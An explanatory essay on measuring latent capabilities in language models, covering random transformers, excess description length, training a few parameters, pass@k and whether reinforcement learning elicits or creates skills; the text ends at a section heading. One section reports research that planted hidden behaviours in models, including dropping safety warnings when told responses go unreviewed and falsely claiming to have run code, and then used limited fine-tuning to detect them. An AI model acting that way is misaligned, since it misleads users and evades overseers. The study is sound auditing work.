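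Most language models are transformers, in which an embedding layer turns each word or symbol into a list of numbers, intermediate layers transform these lists, and an unembedding layer turns the result into a prediction. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) filled the intermediate layers of small transformers with random numbers and trained only the embedding and unembedding layers.

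The random transformers scored 100% on four tasks: adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, finding a labeled item in a long sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. A fully trained LSTM, an older type of network, scored only 53% on the ten-digit addition. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the transformers could already perform the tasks and needed only a suitable way of encoding the inputs and outputs.

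That conclusion is defensible, but only in a loose sense of "already". With 1,024 numbers in each internal list, the random network solved the remainder task perfectly. With 16 it scored 1.3%, although a fully trained network of the same size scored 97.2%. A large random network performs many random computations, and training the outer layers selects useful ones. Before that training, the ability was in the network roughly in the sense that its parts were there.

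The method also failed at memorization. When Zhong and Andreas trained networks to memorize arbitrary combinations of numbers, fully trained networks retained about 80% of them and random ones about 5%. A random network can't already contain facts that somebody has just made up, though it may happen to contain a useful procedure.

The training was also extensive. For the remainder task, the outer layers had roughly 400,000 adjustable numbers, judging by the network's dimensions. For the other three tasks, Zhong and Andreas generated new examples for every training batch.

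A more useful definition limits the budget and adds a comparison. A capability is present, relative to a stated method and budget, if the method brings it out within that budget but fails to do so in a similar model that lacks the relevant background. The budget can be measured in examples, trained parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), bits of information or computing power. The comparison is necessary because a small budget can teach some simple skills from scratch. This definition is a proposal, not an accepted standard.

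### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt a philosophical account of human ability to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried".

On this account, a model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require assuming that the model has intentions. An evaluator can test this by asking for 23 + 34 and then varying the question. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34." Suppose a user tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model isn't adding, because it would still answer 57 if 23 became 24.

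To apply the definition, an evaluator discards the outputs in which the model wasn't attempting the task, then looks for at least one set of conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, in which the remaining attempts reliably succeed. Suppose a model is given 100 addition problems, refuses 60 and gets 38 of the other 40 right. It scores 38% overall but 95% on the problems it attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution if a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

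Their account builds on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with that ability on a particular occasion. An expert who can recognize forged vases still has that skill in a badly lit room. Evaluators observe a model's performance and must infer its competence. Better prompts can improve a model's performance without changing its competence.

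The account also helps explain why different kinds of elicitation work. Harding and Sharadin argue that solved examples in a prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning makes its attempts more likely to succeed. Training on human preferences makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often, but Harding and Sharadin think it mostly leaves the underlying ability in place.

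Experiments on small image generators suggest that a model can have a capability well before ordinary prompts elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Partway through training, the researchers could get a model to draw a small blue circle by altering its internal representations directly, but the ordinary prompt for one did not work until later.

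Testers who relied on prompts would have concluded that the ability was absent. But Park and colleagues knew which combination to look for, in a tiny world of shapes, sizes and colors. Nobody has a list of the combinations to look for in a large language model. Finding the right internal change also takes effort, so testers should state how much effort they allow for it, as they should for training.

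In their philosophical account, Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model because fine-tuning differs from the original training only in degree, so the new model's success doesn't strictly show that the original had the ability. They accept it as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computing power compared with the original training, but they don't give a threshold. They also suggest using the amount of computing power required to measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

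### Counting the bits a model learns

Donoway and colleagues propose using excess description length (EDL), a measure of how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples, to distinguish elicitation from teaching. A model that can already do a task should need only a few examples to show it which task to do, while a model that can't must also learn the skill from them.

The calculation starts with the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answer. In bits, the loss is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of about 93% gives 0.1 bits. Researchers record the loss on each example before the model trains on it and add up these losses over the first pass through the data. When training is complete, they measure the average loss on new examples from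 the same source. Then they calculate:

EDL = sum of the losses on the n training examples − n × final test loss

Suppose two models each train on ten examples. Both start with a loss of 1.0 bit and finish with a test loss of 0.1. One improves abruptly after the first example, and the other improves by the same amount with each example.

| Model | Loss on each example before training on it (bits) | Sum | 10 × final test loss | EDL |
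|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt improvement | 1.0, then 0.1 nine times | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Steady improvement | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The two models end up equally good, so comparing their scores before and after would not distinguish them. But the model that improved steadily absorbed five times as much information as the one that improved abruptly. This difference is consistent with the steady model having to acquire the skill and the abrupt one only having to find out what to do.

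The formula comes from the theory of data compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a set of questions he already has, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice can use the model's predictions to compress each answer, so an answer the model gives a high probability takes few bits to send and an unlikely one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The total number of bits sent is the sum of the losses. The final test loss is the average number of bits Alice would still need per answer to new questions, using the trained model. EDL is the total bits sent minus the bits she would need for the same number of new answers. It measures the part of the message that has become general knowledge in the model.

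A great deal of training can produce no EDL if the answers are random. If a model trains on ten yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, encoding the answers takes about 10 bits in total. The final model may have memorized all ten, but encoding each new answer still takes 1 bit, so EDL is zero.

At the other extreme, one example can be enough. A model given "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on how it interprets the question. If a model had eight equally likely interpretations of a task, each leading to a different answer, the first example would provide log₂(8), or 3, bits of information, which is enough to identify the right interpretation. Only 3 bits might improve the model's performance enormously, because it already had all eight skills.

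As the dataset grows, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall from the start when training elicits a capability, but to rise and then fall when training teaches one. They illustrate teaching with a task made up of many separate concepts, each of which the model has to see at least once. Early examples help with only a few concepts, so they do little for performance on the whole task. If there are 100 concepts and learning each one saves 1 bit whenever it comes up, their formula gives an EDL per example of 0.18 bits for 50 examples, 0.30 bits for 179 and 0.19 bits for 500. The figure rises while the model is still learning new concepts and falls once further examples mostly repeat what it knows.

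The best evidence for EDL comes from experiments that changed what a model knew. When researchers first taught it a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, the main task began to look like elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the background knowledge themselves, they didn't have to guess whether it was present.

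*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the same measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training settings, so it does not directly measure what a model contains. With a very low learning rate, a model changes little after each example, and its losses stay high for longer. The same model could produce either row of the table above depending on how researchers trained it, so comparisons only make sense if the training procedure is the same.

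A model may also use its first training examples to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12". Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that learning the format doesn't look like learning the skill. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on correct answers, and not reinforcement learning.

Simple new habits can also look like latent capabilities. A model trained on answers that end in the word "banana" would probably adopt the habit after an example or two. Its loss would drop abruptly, as in elicitation, even though the habit was entirely new. It helps to train a comparison model that has no relevant background. If that model learns the task with as little training, fast learning is only weak evidence about what the original model already knew.

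### Training a handful of parameters

Researchers can also limit how much of the model training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, measured how performance improved as the number of trained parameters grew. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

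At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, about the length of a long sentence. That is very little room for a new skill, so most of the improvement probably came from what the model already contained. With 10,000 parameters, the limit is 20,000 bytes, or several pages of text. Recovering half the gap with 100 parameters is therefore stronger evidence of latent ability than recovering 95% of it with 10,000.

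The results also show no natural boundary between elicitation and teaching. A smooth, S-shaped logistic curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered, so evaluators have to choose a cutoff. The parameter counts are upper limits on what a model needs, because the researchers chose the parameters at random and a better choice might achieve the same result with fewer.

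In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of a version of Qwen2.5, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too small to contain a course in arithmetic. Because 91% is a final score, it doesn't by itself show how much the training added. Across harder math tests, the method recovered 90% of the improvement from ordinary training while training a thousandth as many parameters.

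The size of the update needed depended heavily on the training method. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. At that ratio, 13 parameters with reinforcement learning might correspond to 1,300 to 13,000 with supervised fine-tuning. An evaluator who used supervised fine-tuning with 100 parameters could conclude that a model lacked an ability that reinforcement learning would have brought out with 13.

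| Source | Starting model | What the researchers trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Andreas | Small transformer with random weights | Outer layers, roughly 400,000 parameters | 100% on the remainder task |
| *Quantifying Elicitation* | Pretrained language models | 10–100 random parameters | Up to 50% of the performance gap |
| *Quantifying Elicitation* | Pretrained language models | Thousands to tens of thousands of parameters | 95% of the performance gap |
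| Morris and colleagues | Qwen2.5, about 8 billion parameters | 13 parameters, with reinforcement learning | 91% on GSM8K |

The tasks differ too much to compare scores directly, but the number of trained parameters helps clarify what "present" means. The random transformer needed thousands of times as many as the smallest budgets for language models, so its success is much weaker evidence that the ability was there beforehand. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing skills. But when it changes only 26 bytes, most of what the model uses to solve the problems must have been in the model already or in the problems themselves.

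### What the share of the gap leaves out

The performance gap in these experiments has a simple definition. If researchers test a model before training, after limited training and after full fine-tuning, then:

share of gap recovered = (score after limited training − starting score) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − starting score)

Suppose a model scores 20% at first, 50% when researchers train 100 parameters, and 80% after full fine-tuning. The limited training gained 30 points, half of the 60 gained by full fine-tuning. That may not be half of the model's hidden ability, because 80% is only what one known training method achieved.

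Suppose another team finds a better method and gets the same model to 95%. The limited training still scores 50%, but it now recovers only 30 / 75, or 40%, of the gap. If the original full fine-tuning had gone badly and stopped at 60%, the share would have been 75%. The share can change a lot even when the model and the limited training stay the same.

The starting score has a similar weakness. If a better prompt raises it from 20% to 40%, the share in the original example falls from 50% to 25%, because limited training now contributes 10 of the 40 available points. An evaluator who starts with a careless prompt will credit training with gains that a better prompt could have produced.

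This ratio divides one method's gain by another's, whereas an oil field's recovery factor divides the oil recovered by all the oil originally in place. It is like comparing the output of a cheap project with that of an expensive one in the same field, which doesn't show how much oil either project would leave behind.

The ratio is still useful, partly because it gives a minimum for how much of full fine-tuning's improvement required very little new information. If changing 100 parameters achieves half of the improvement on a task, that minimum is half. The other half could be ability that is harder to reach or something that full fine-tuning taught, and the ratio can't distinguish between them. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't rule out further latent ability that neither method had found.

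### A possible test for hidden content

Another way to find behaviors that ordinary tests miss is to limit how many parameters fine-tuning can change. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of a behavior, such as an assistant claiming to have run code when it hasn't, but allow only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has a hidden tendency toward the behavior should learn it with fewer trained parameters than a model that doesn't.

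Another model scores how strongly the responses show the behavior. Since some behaviors are harder to learn than others, the researchers divide the score by the one they get without the limit:

recovered elicitability = score when a fraction of the parameters can change ÷ score when all of them can change

For example, a score of 48 with 5% of the parameters and 75 with all of them gives a ratio of 0.64. This ratio means little by itself, so the researchers repeat the procedure on controls. A control can be a similar model they believe lacks the behavior, or a different behavior they don't expect to find in the same model.

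They first planted bad behaviors in five copies of a small Qwen model. One copy, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers when told in its instructions that nobody would review its responses. Each copy had a partner that always behaved well. Ten standard techniques for provoking bad behavior failed to distinguish the copies from their partners. Limited fine-tuning on 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs, even though the training examples didn't include the instructions that triggered the behavior.

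The researchers then trained each of the five altered models on examples of all five behaviors. Four of the models readily learned their own hidden behavior but not the others. The fifth had a hidden habit of leaving long tasks unfinished, and none of the models, including that one, learned this behavior well from limited fine-tuning. A model that already has a behavior can therefore do poorly on this test if the behavior is hard to learn from a small update.

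For a harder test, Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model in which they had planted nothing. An earlier large-scale search by other researchers had found prompts that led the model to falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. For this model, Kane's team trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors. With too few trainable parameters, the model learned none of the three behaviors, and with all of the adapter's parameters trainable, it learned all three.

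The result matches the earlier search, but it has more than one possible explanation. Developers commonly train models not to abuse users or encourage drug use. Qwen may have learned these behaviors slowly because its earlier training discouraged them more strongly than it discouraged false claims about code.

A test on Google's Gemma 3 used more neutral controls. After several turns of conversation, this model tends to express what looks like emotional distress. It learned to do so openly with 5% of the adapter's parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds. Because these controls are neutral, resistance from safety training is a less likely explanation for the difference. The method's main limit is that it measures whether a model tends to do something, not whether it can. Gemma can presumably write Greek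 when a user asks, even though it needed more parameters to learn to do so unprompted. Kane and colleagues say they are studying behaviors that models are capable of but exhibit at different rates.

The best fraction of parameters also varies. Most of the planted behaviors showed up most clearly at 3–10%, while those in a separate set of seven altered models did so at 10–20%. Gemma needed 15–25% to show its full distress in a comparison with two other models, but 5% was enough in the comparison with Greek and birds. An auditor therefore can't choose one fraction in advance and treat it as the boundary between hidden and absent behaviors. The researchers have not established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a real behavior. It also works only for behaviors that an auditor already suspects and can illustrate.

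Researchers might be able to adapt the method to skills. Kane and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little fine-tuning revealed abilities that researchers had hidden behind a password, and a few training steps restored abilities that developers had tried to erase. In those cases, however, the researchers knew the model had once had the ability. To interpret a result for an unknown skill, researchers would need to know how a similar model without the skill responds to the same training.

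Researchers can create models known to have a skill by planting it, as in *The Elicitation Game*. Suitable models known to lack a skill are harder to find. Researchers can leave a skill out of a small model's training data, but they can't easily do so for a model trained on much of the internet. They could choose a large model that has failed every test of the skill so far, but a model with a latent ability could fail the same tests.

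## Does reinforcement learning draw out existing skills or create new ones?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has driven much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about where its gains come from. Some think RL mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already give occasionally. If so, RL is like a better way to recover oil from a known field. Others think RL can create skills, in which case a low estimate made before training was not a mistake. Excess description length doesn't cover RL, but other experiments suggest that each side is right in some situations, depending largely on what the model could do before RL.

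### Learning from right and wrong answers

The dispute is mainly about RL on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem without being shown a correct one, and the checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

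GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

If one attempt in eight is right, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a problem gives the algorithm no reward signal. The model can then improve on it only through what it learns from other problems. Even rare successes matter a lot, because a problem that the model solves 2% of the time gives a signal in about 15% of groups of eight.

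### Counting successes over many tries

Researchers measure rare successes with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 0.98^100, or about 13%, chance of failing 100 times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, called pass@100, is therefore about 87%, although a tester who asked only once would almost always see it fail.

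Since nobody knows p, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of 10 answers is correct, the estimated pass@5 is 50%, because five answers picked at random have an even chance of including the correct one.

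The simple formula applies to a single problem, not to the average score on a benchmark. A model that averages 2% might solve each problem on 2% of attempts, which gives a pass@100 of 87%. It might instead solve 2% of the problems every time and never solve the others, which gives a pass@100 of 2%.

With a large k, a model can also succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one, so researchers have to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

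### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, on six sets of problems. The number of attempts per problem, k, went as high as 128 or 1,024. They also tested models on programming and on problems that include images, although those models had already received some fine-tuning before RL.

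The RL-trained models did better with one try. As the number of tries increased, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 tries per problem.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

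| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@100. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on each attempt. Its average pass@1 is 5% and its average pass@100 is over 99%. If training raises the chance to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@100 falls to 50%.

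Results for individual problems fit this account. The original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The original model doesn't seem to have succeeded by guessing. The researchers read its solutions to 25 of the hardest school math problems it had answered correctly and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24.

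These results are good evidence that testers who ask a base model only once can miss much of what it can do. With 256 tries and a checker, the base model solved 69% of the olympiad-level problems, compared with 28% for the RL-trained model on one try. For tasks with a reliable checker, repeated sampling alone is a powerful elicitation method. Without a checker, somebody has to find the right answer among 256 candidates, and taking the most common answer won't find one that appears 2% of the time. This makes RL's improvement in pass@1 valuable even if RL adds no new solutions.

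The evidence is weaker on the general question of whether RL can create skills. The models were small and the runs were short, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much more RL would overtake its base model. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 increased pass@128 slightly.

Later results were also less uniform. Cai and colleagues tested ordinary RL on five models and found that it lowered average pass@256 by only 0.5 points, but the average combined large gains and losses. Pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME and fell from 73.6% to 55.4% for Llama 3.1 on a broader set of math problems.

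### How much reweighting can explain

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how RL could raise a score sharply without producing any new behavior. Developers often add a penalty to RL that discourages the model from moving far from its original probabilities. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best possible result of this training is:

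new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose a base model gives the right answer 2% of the time, the right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.2:

| Answer | Base probability | Multiplier | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.02 | exp(5) ≈ 148.4 | 2.97 | 75% |
| All others | 0.98 | exp(0) = 1 | 0.98 | 25% |

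The model's score on this problem rises from 2% to about 75%, although it gives no answer that it couldn't give before. Before training, a tester could have found the right answer by sampling, since the model's pass@100 was 87%.

The formula applies however rare an answer is, which makes it misleading for very rare ones. With β at 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million answer into the usual one. But RL learns from answers the model samples. At eight attempts per group, the algorithm would need about 125,000 groups on that problem, on average, to sample the answer once. Language models also give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so "the base model could have produced it" is true of nearly anything.

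Li and Liu therefore propose the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training that makes those behaviors more reliable is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation. They distinguish four situations:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** the model already shows the behavior regularly, and examples or rewards make it steadier. Following a required format is often like this.
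- **Tail reweighting:** the behavior is rare on a single try but appears over many tries, as in the 2% example.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** success requires a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps may get the model through.
- **Unsupported regimes:** the behavior is out of reach, and neither examples nor the model's own attempts contain it. The model needs new information or a different learning process.

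RL and supervised fine-tuning can each either amplify what a model already does or add something new. Fine-tuning can add something new when it uses a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5 trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, stayed well above its base model at every k they tested.

Li and Liu's conceptual paper reports no experiments and offers no standard way to measure accessible support. That set also depends on the sampling budget, because a solution that appears once in 10,000 tries is likely to turn up in 100,000 tries but not in 100. The formula doesn't describe every RL run, since Yue and colleagues left out the penalty in their controlled comparisons. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell considerably.

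### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that studies like Yue's had tested RL on problems that base models could mostly solve already, which left little need for the models to learn new methods. The researchers designed a task that the model couldn't have seen in pretraining, using 25 functions that alter strings of text and have uninformative names such as func_16.

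Llama 3.1 first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the output of another. They tested it on combinations of functions that they had held back from RL.

After RL only on problems with two nested functions, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three and from 1% to 15% on problems with four. RL on single functions left accuracy on three-function problems near zero, and fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems never raised it above 2.6%. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew the game's basic operations, but had never practiced combining them, reached 35% on three-step problems.

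Yuan and colleagues disagree with Yue and colleagues partly over what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a systematic combination of known skills as new, while someone who requires new components would call this elicitation. But the two groups also disagree about the facts. Yuan and colleagues found that on the hardest combinations, the model's pass@k was near zero before RL and substantially higher afterward, a kind of gain that Yue and colleagues did not find.

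*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, simplifies logic circuits. After RL, the model found compressed solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely found within 1,024 tries before.

Reweighting alone could produce even a gain this large. If "rarely" meant a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries, the original model's chance was about 1 in 10,000 per try. If the trained model has a 50% chance in 16 tries, its chance is about 4% per try. Li and Liu's formula gives that increase with a β of about 0.17. What the model learned is better evidence of something new than the size of the gain. In a smaller model, where the researchers could inspect every step, RL merged sequences of simple steps into valid shortcuts, which the model then reused. Qwen3-4B also applied its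 shortcuts to a type of problem that it had never needed to solve in training.

Evidence from more ordinary mathematics is mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second depends on the answer to the first. This training raised average accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over eight answers, so they can't show whether the base models would have caught up with more tries.

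*OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, found that models that did well on two separate math skills after RL almost always failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because the training never rewarded combining skills. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on Countdown carried over to larger problems and to solutions with structures the model hadn't seen in training.

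Cai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, ProRL, as evidence that prolonged, carefully controlled RL can extend the range of problems a model solves. In *h1* (2025), researchers chain school math problems together and lengthen the chains as the model improves. Training on chains of one length makes the model succeed at the next length often enough for RL to reinforce those successes.

### What the model needs before RL starts

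Several controlled studies vary what a model knows before RL and then give every version the same RL training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses a task with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G.

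The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, with the figures after RL averaged over three runs:

| Training before RL | pass@1, before and after RL | pass@64, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

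The version that had learned both operations separately performed each perfectly, but it learned nothing from RL about combining them because it never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples were enough to get RL started. With 300, most of the gain was in pass@1, as in tail reweighting.

After learning F and G separately, Google's Gemma-3-1B also scored zero on the test problems at 64 tries, but in its case RL raised pass@1 to 48%. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL began. Those few successes probably explain why RL worked, although the test had not revealed them.

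Testing the components separately can also mislead. Some models, trained on G only within combined examples, almost always failed to perform G alone, even though they used it correctly in some complete solutions. An evaluator who tested only the components would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill.

Pretraining matters in a similar way. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. The researchers counted a solution as correct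 only if its steps were also right, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

They also varied how often the models saw a second kind of story problem in pretraining. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, RL failed to extend the models' skills to them. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems of this kind with 20 operations, although the ones in pretraining had only two. A small amount of relevant pretraining data can therefore determine whether later RL works.

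Models that score the same before RL can also perform very differently after it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both ways. All three scored about 80% on short puzzles. After RL on longer ones, the forward-only version leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%, while the version that knew both methods reached at least 95%. RL had mainly taught that version which method to use for which puzzle, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge.

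When a model never succeeds, developers can supply some of the missing steps. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model couldn't solve, or could barely solve, in 256 tries, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before applying RL. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Counting each model separately, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their base models had failed on. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 that their base models had solved.

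This is real expansion by the pass@k standard, but the training used a teacher's solutions, which came from outside the model. The researchers compared their method with the base models and with ordinary RL, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from RL.

### Training a model on its own judgments

Training a model without outside answers gives clearer evidence of latent ability. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on labels the models had produced themselves. One task was to judge whether a solution to a math problem was correct.

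The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes labels one at a time. It favors sets of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, which suggests the labels follow a single idea the model already has. It also removes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same question as correct. Without this step, giving every example the same label would score well.

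Models trained this way judged math solutions and the truth of factual claims about as well as models trained on the correct labels. With ordinary prompts, the same base models often did no better than chance. The method guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post with 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for human annotators. The researchers also used it to help train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

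The researchers chose the tasks and the consistency rules but didn't supply the answers, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to make these judgments.

Label-free training can reveal a latent ability, but its failure doesn't show that the ability is missing. Wen and colleagues tested their method on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. The model could presumably recognize the word "sun", but nothing indicated that this was the criterion.

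### Recovery, addition and assembly

RL most resembles better oil recovery when pass@1 rises and pass@k at large k stays about the same, because the solutions were already available to anyone willing to sample many answers and check them. In oil industry terms, sampling and RL are two projects for the same accumulation. Sampling takes more compute each time someone uses the model, while RL takes more at the start. RL can also put some solutions out of reach, as when pass@256 fell from 69% to 64%. A developer who keeps a copy of the base model can go back to it, whereas an oil company usually can't undo damage to a reservoir.

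Training on a stronger model's solutions is more like pumping in oil from another field and counting it in this field's reserves. The resulting model may be just as useful, but its improvement doesn't show that the first estimate was too low.

Combined skills don't fit either description. In Yuan's experiment, the model already had the individual functions but could not reliably combine them. The oil analogy doesn't cover this case, because a well extracts oil that already exists in the rock rather than assembling it from parts.

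Scores for one try can't distinguish these cases. Suppose three models each improve from 10% to 50% on one try. The first model's pass@256 was 80% both before and after RL. The second model's pass@256 rose from 12% to 60% after RL on its own attempts, and the third's rose by the same amount after training on a teacher's solutions. The first result looks like recovery, the second like assembly and the third like addition. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs at least the base model's pass@k at a stated k, the same figure after training, and the source of the training solutions.

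If RL has produced a combined skill in similar models, an evaluator might also want to count that skill as a contingent resource for a model that has never shown it. Qu's experiment suggests that evaluators should be at least as strict about such evidence as SPE is about evidence from similar reservoirs. The same RL training raised Gemma from zero to 48% but left two Qwen models at zero, even though all three had learned both operations perfectly.

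## How much have fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds added to existing models?

A better prompt has improved some models as much as nine times the training, while a more elaborate scaffold has given others no measurable gain. The largest improvements have usually come from supplying something the model plainly lacked, such as room to write out its reasoning, a search engine or enough time to finish the job. Each gain described below was measured without changing the underlying model, except that some methods fine-tuned it.

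### Pricing an improvement in training compute

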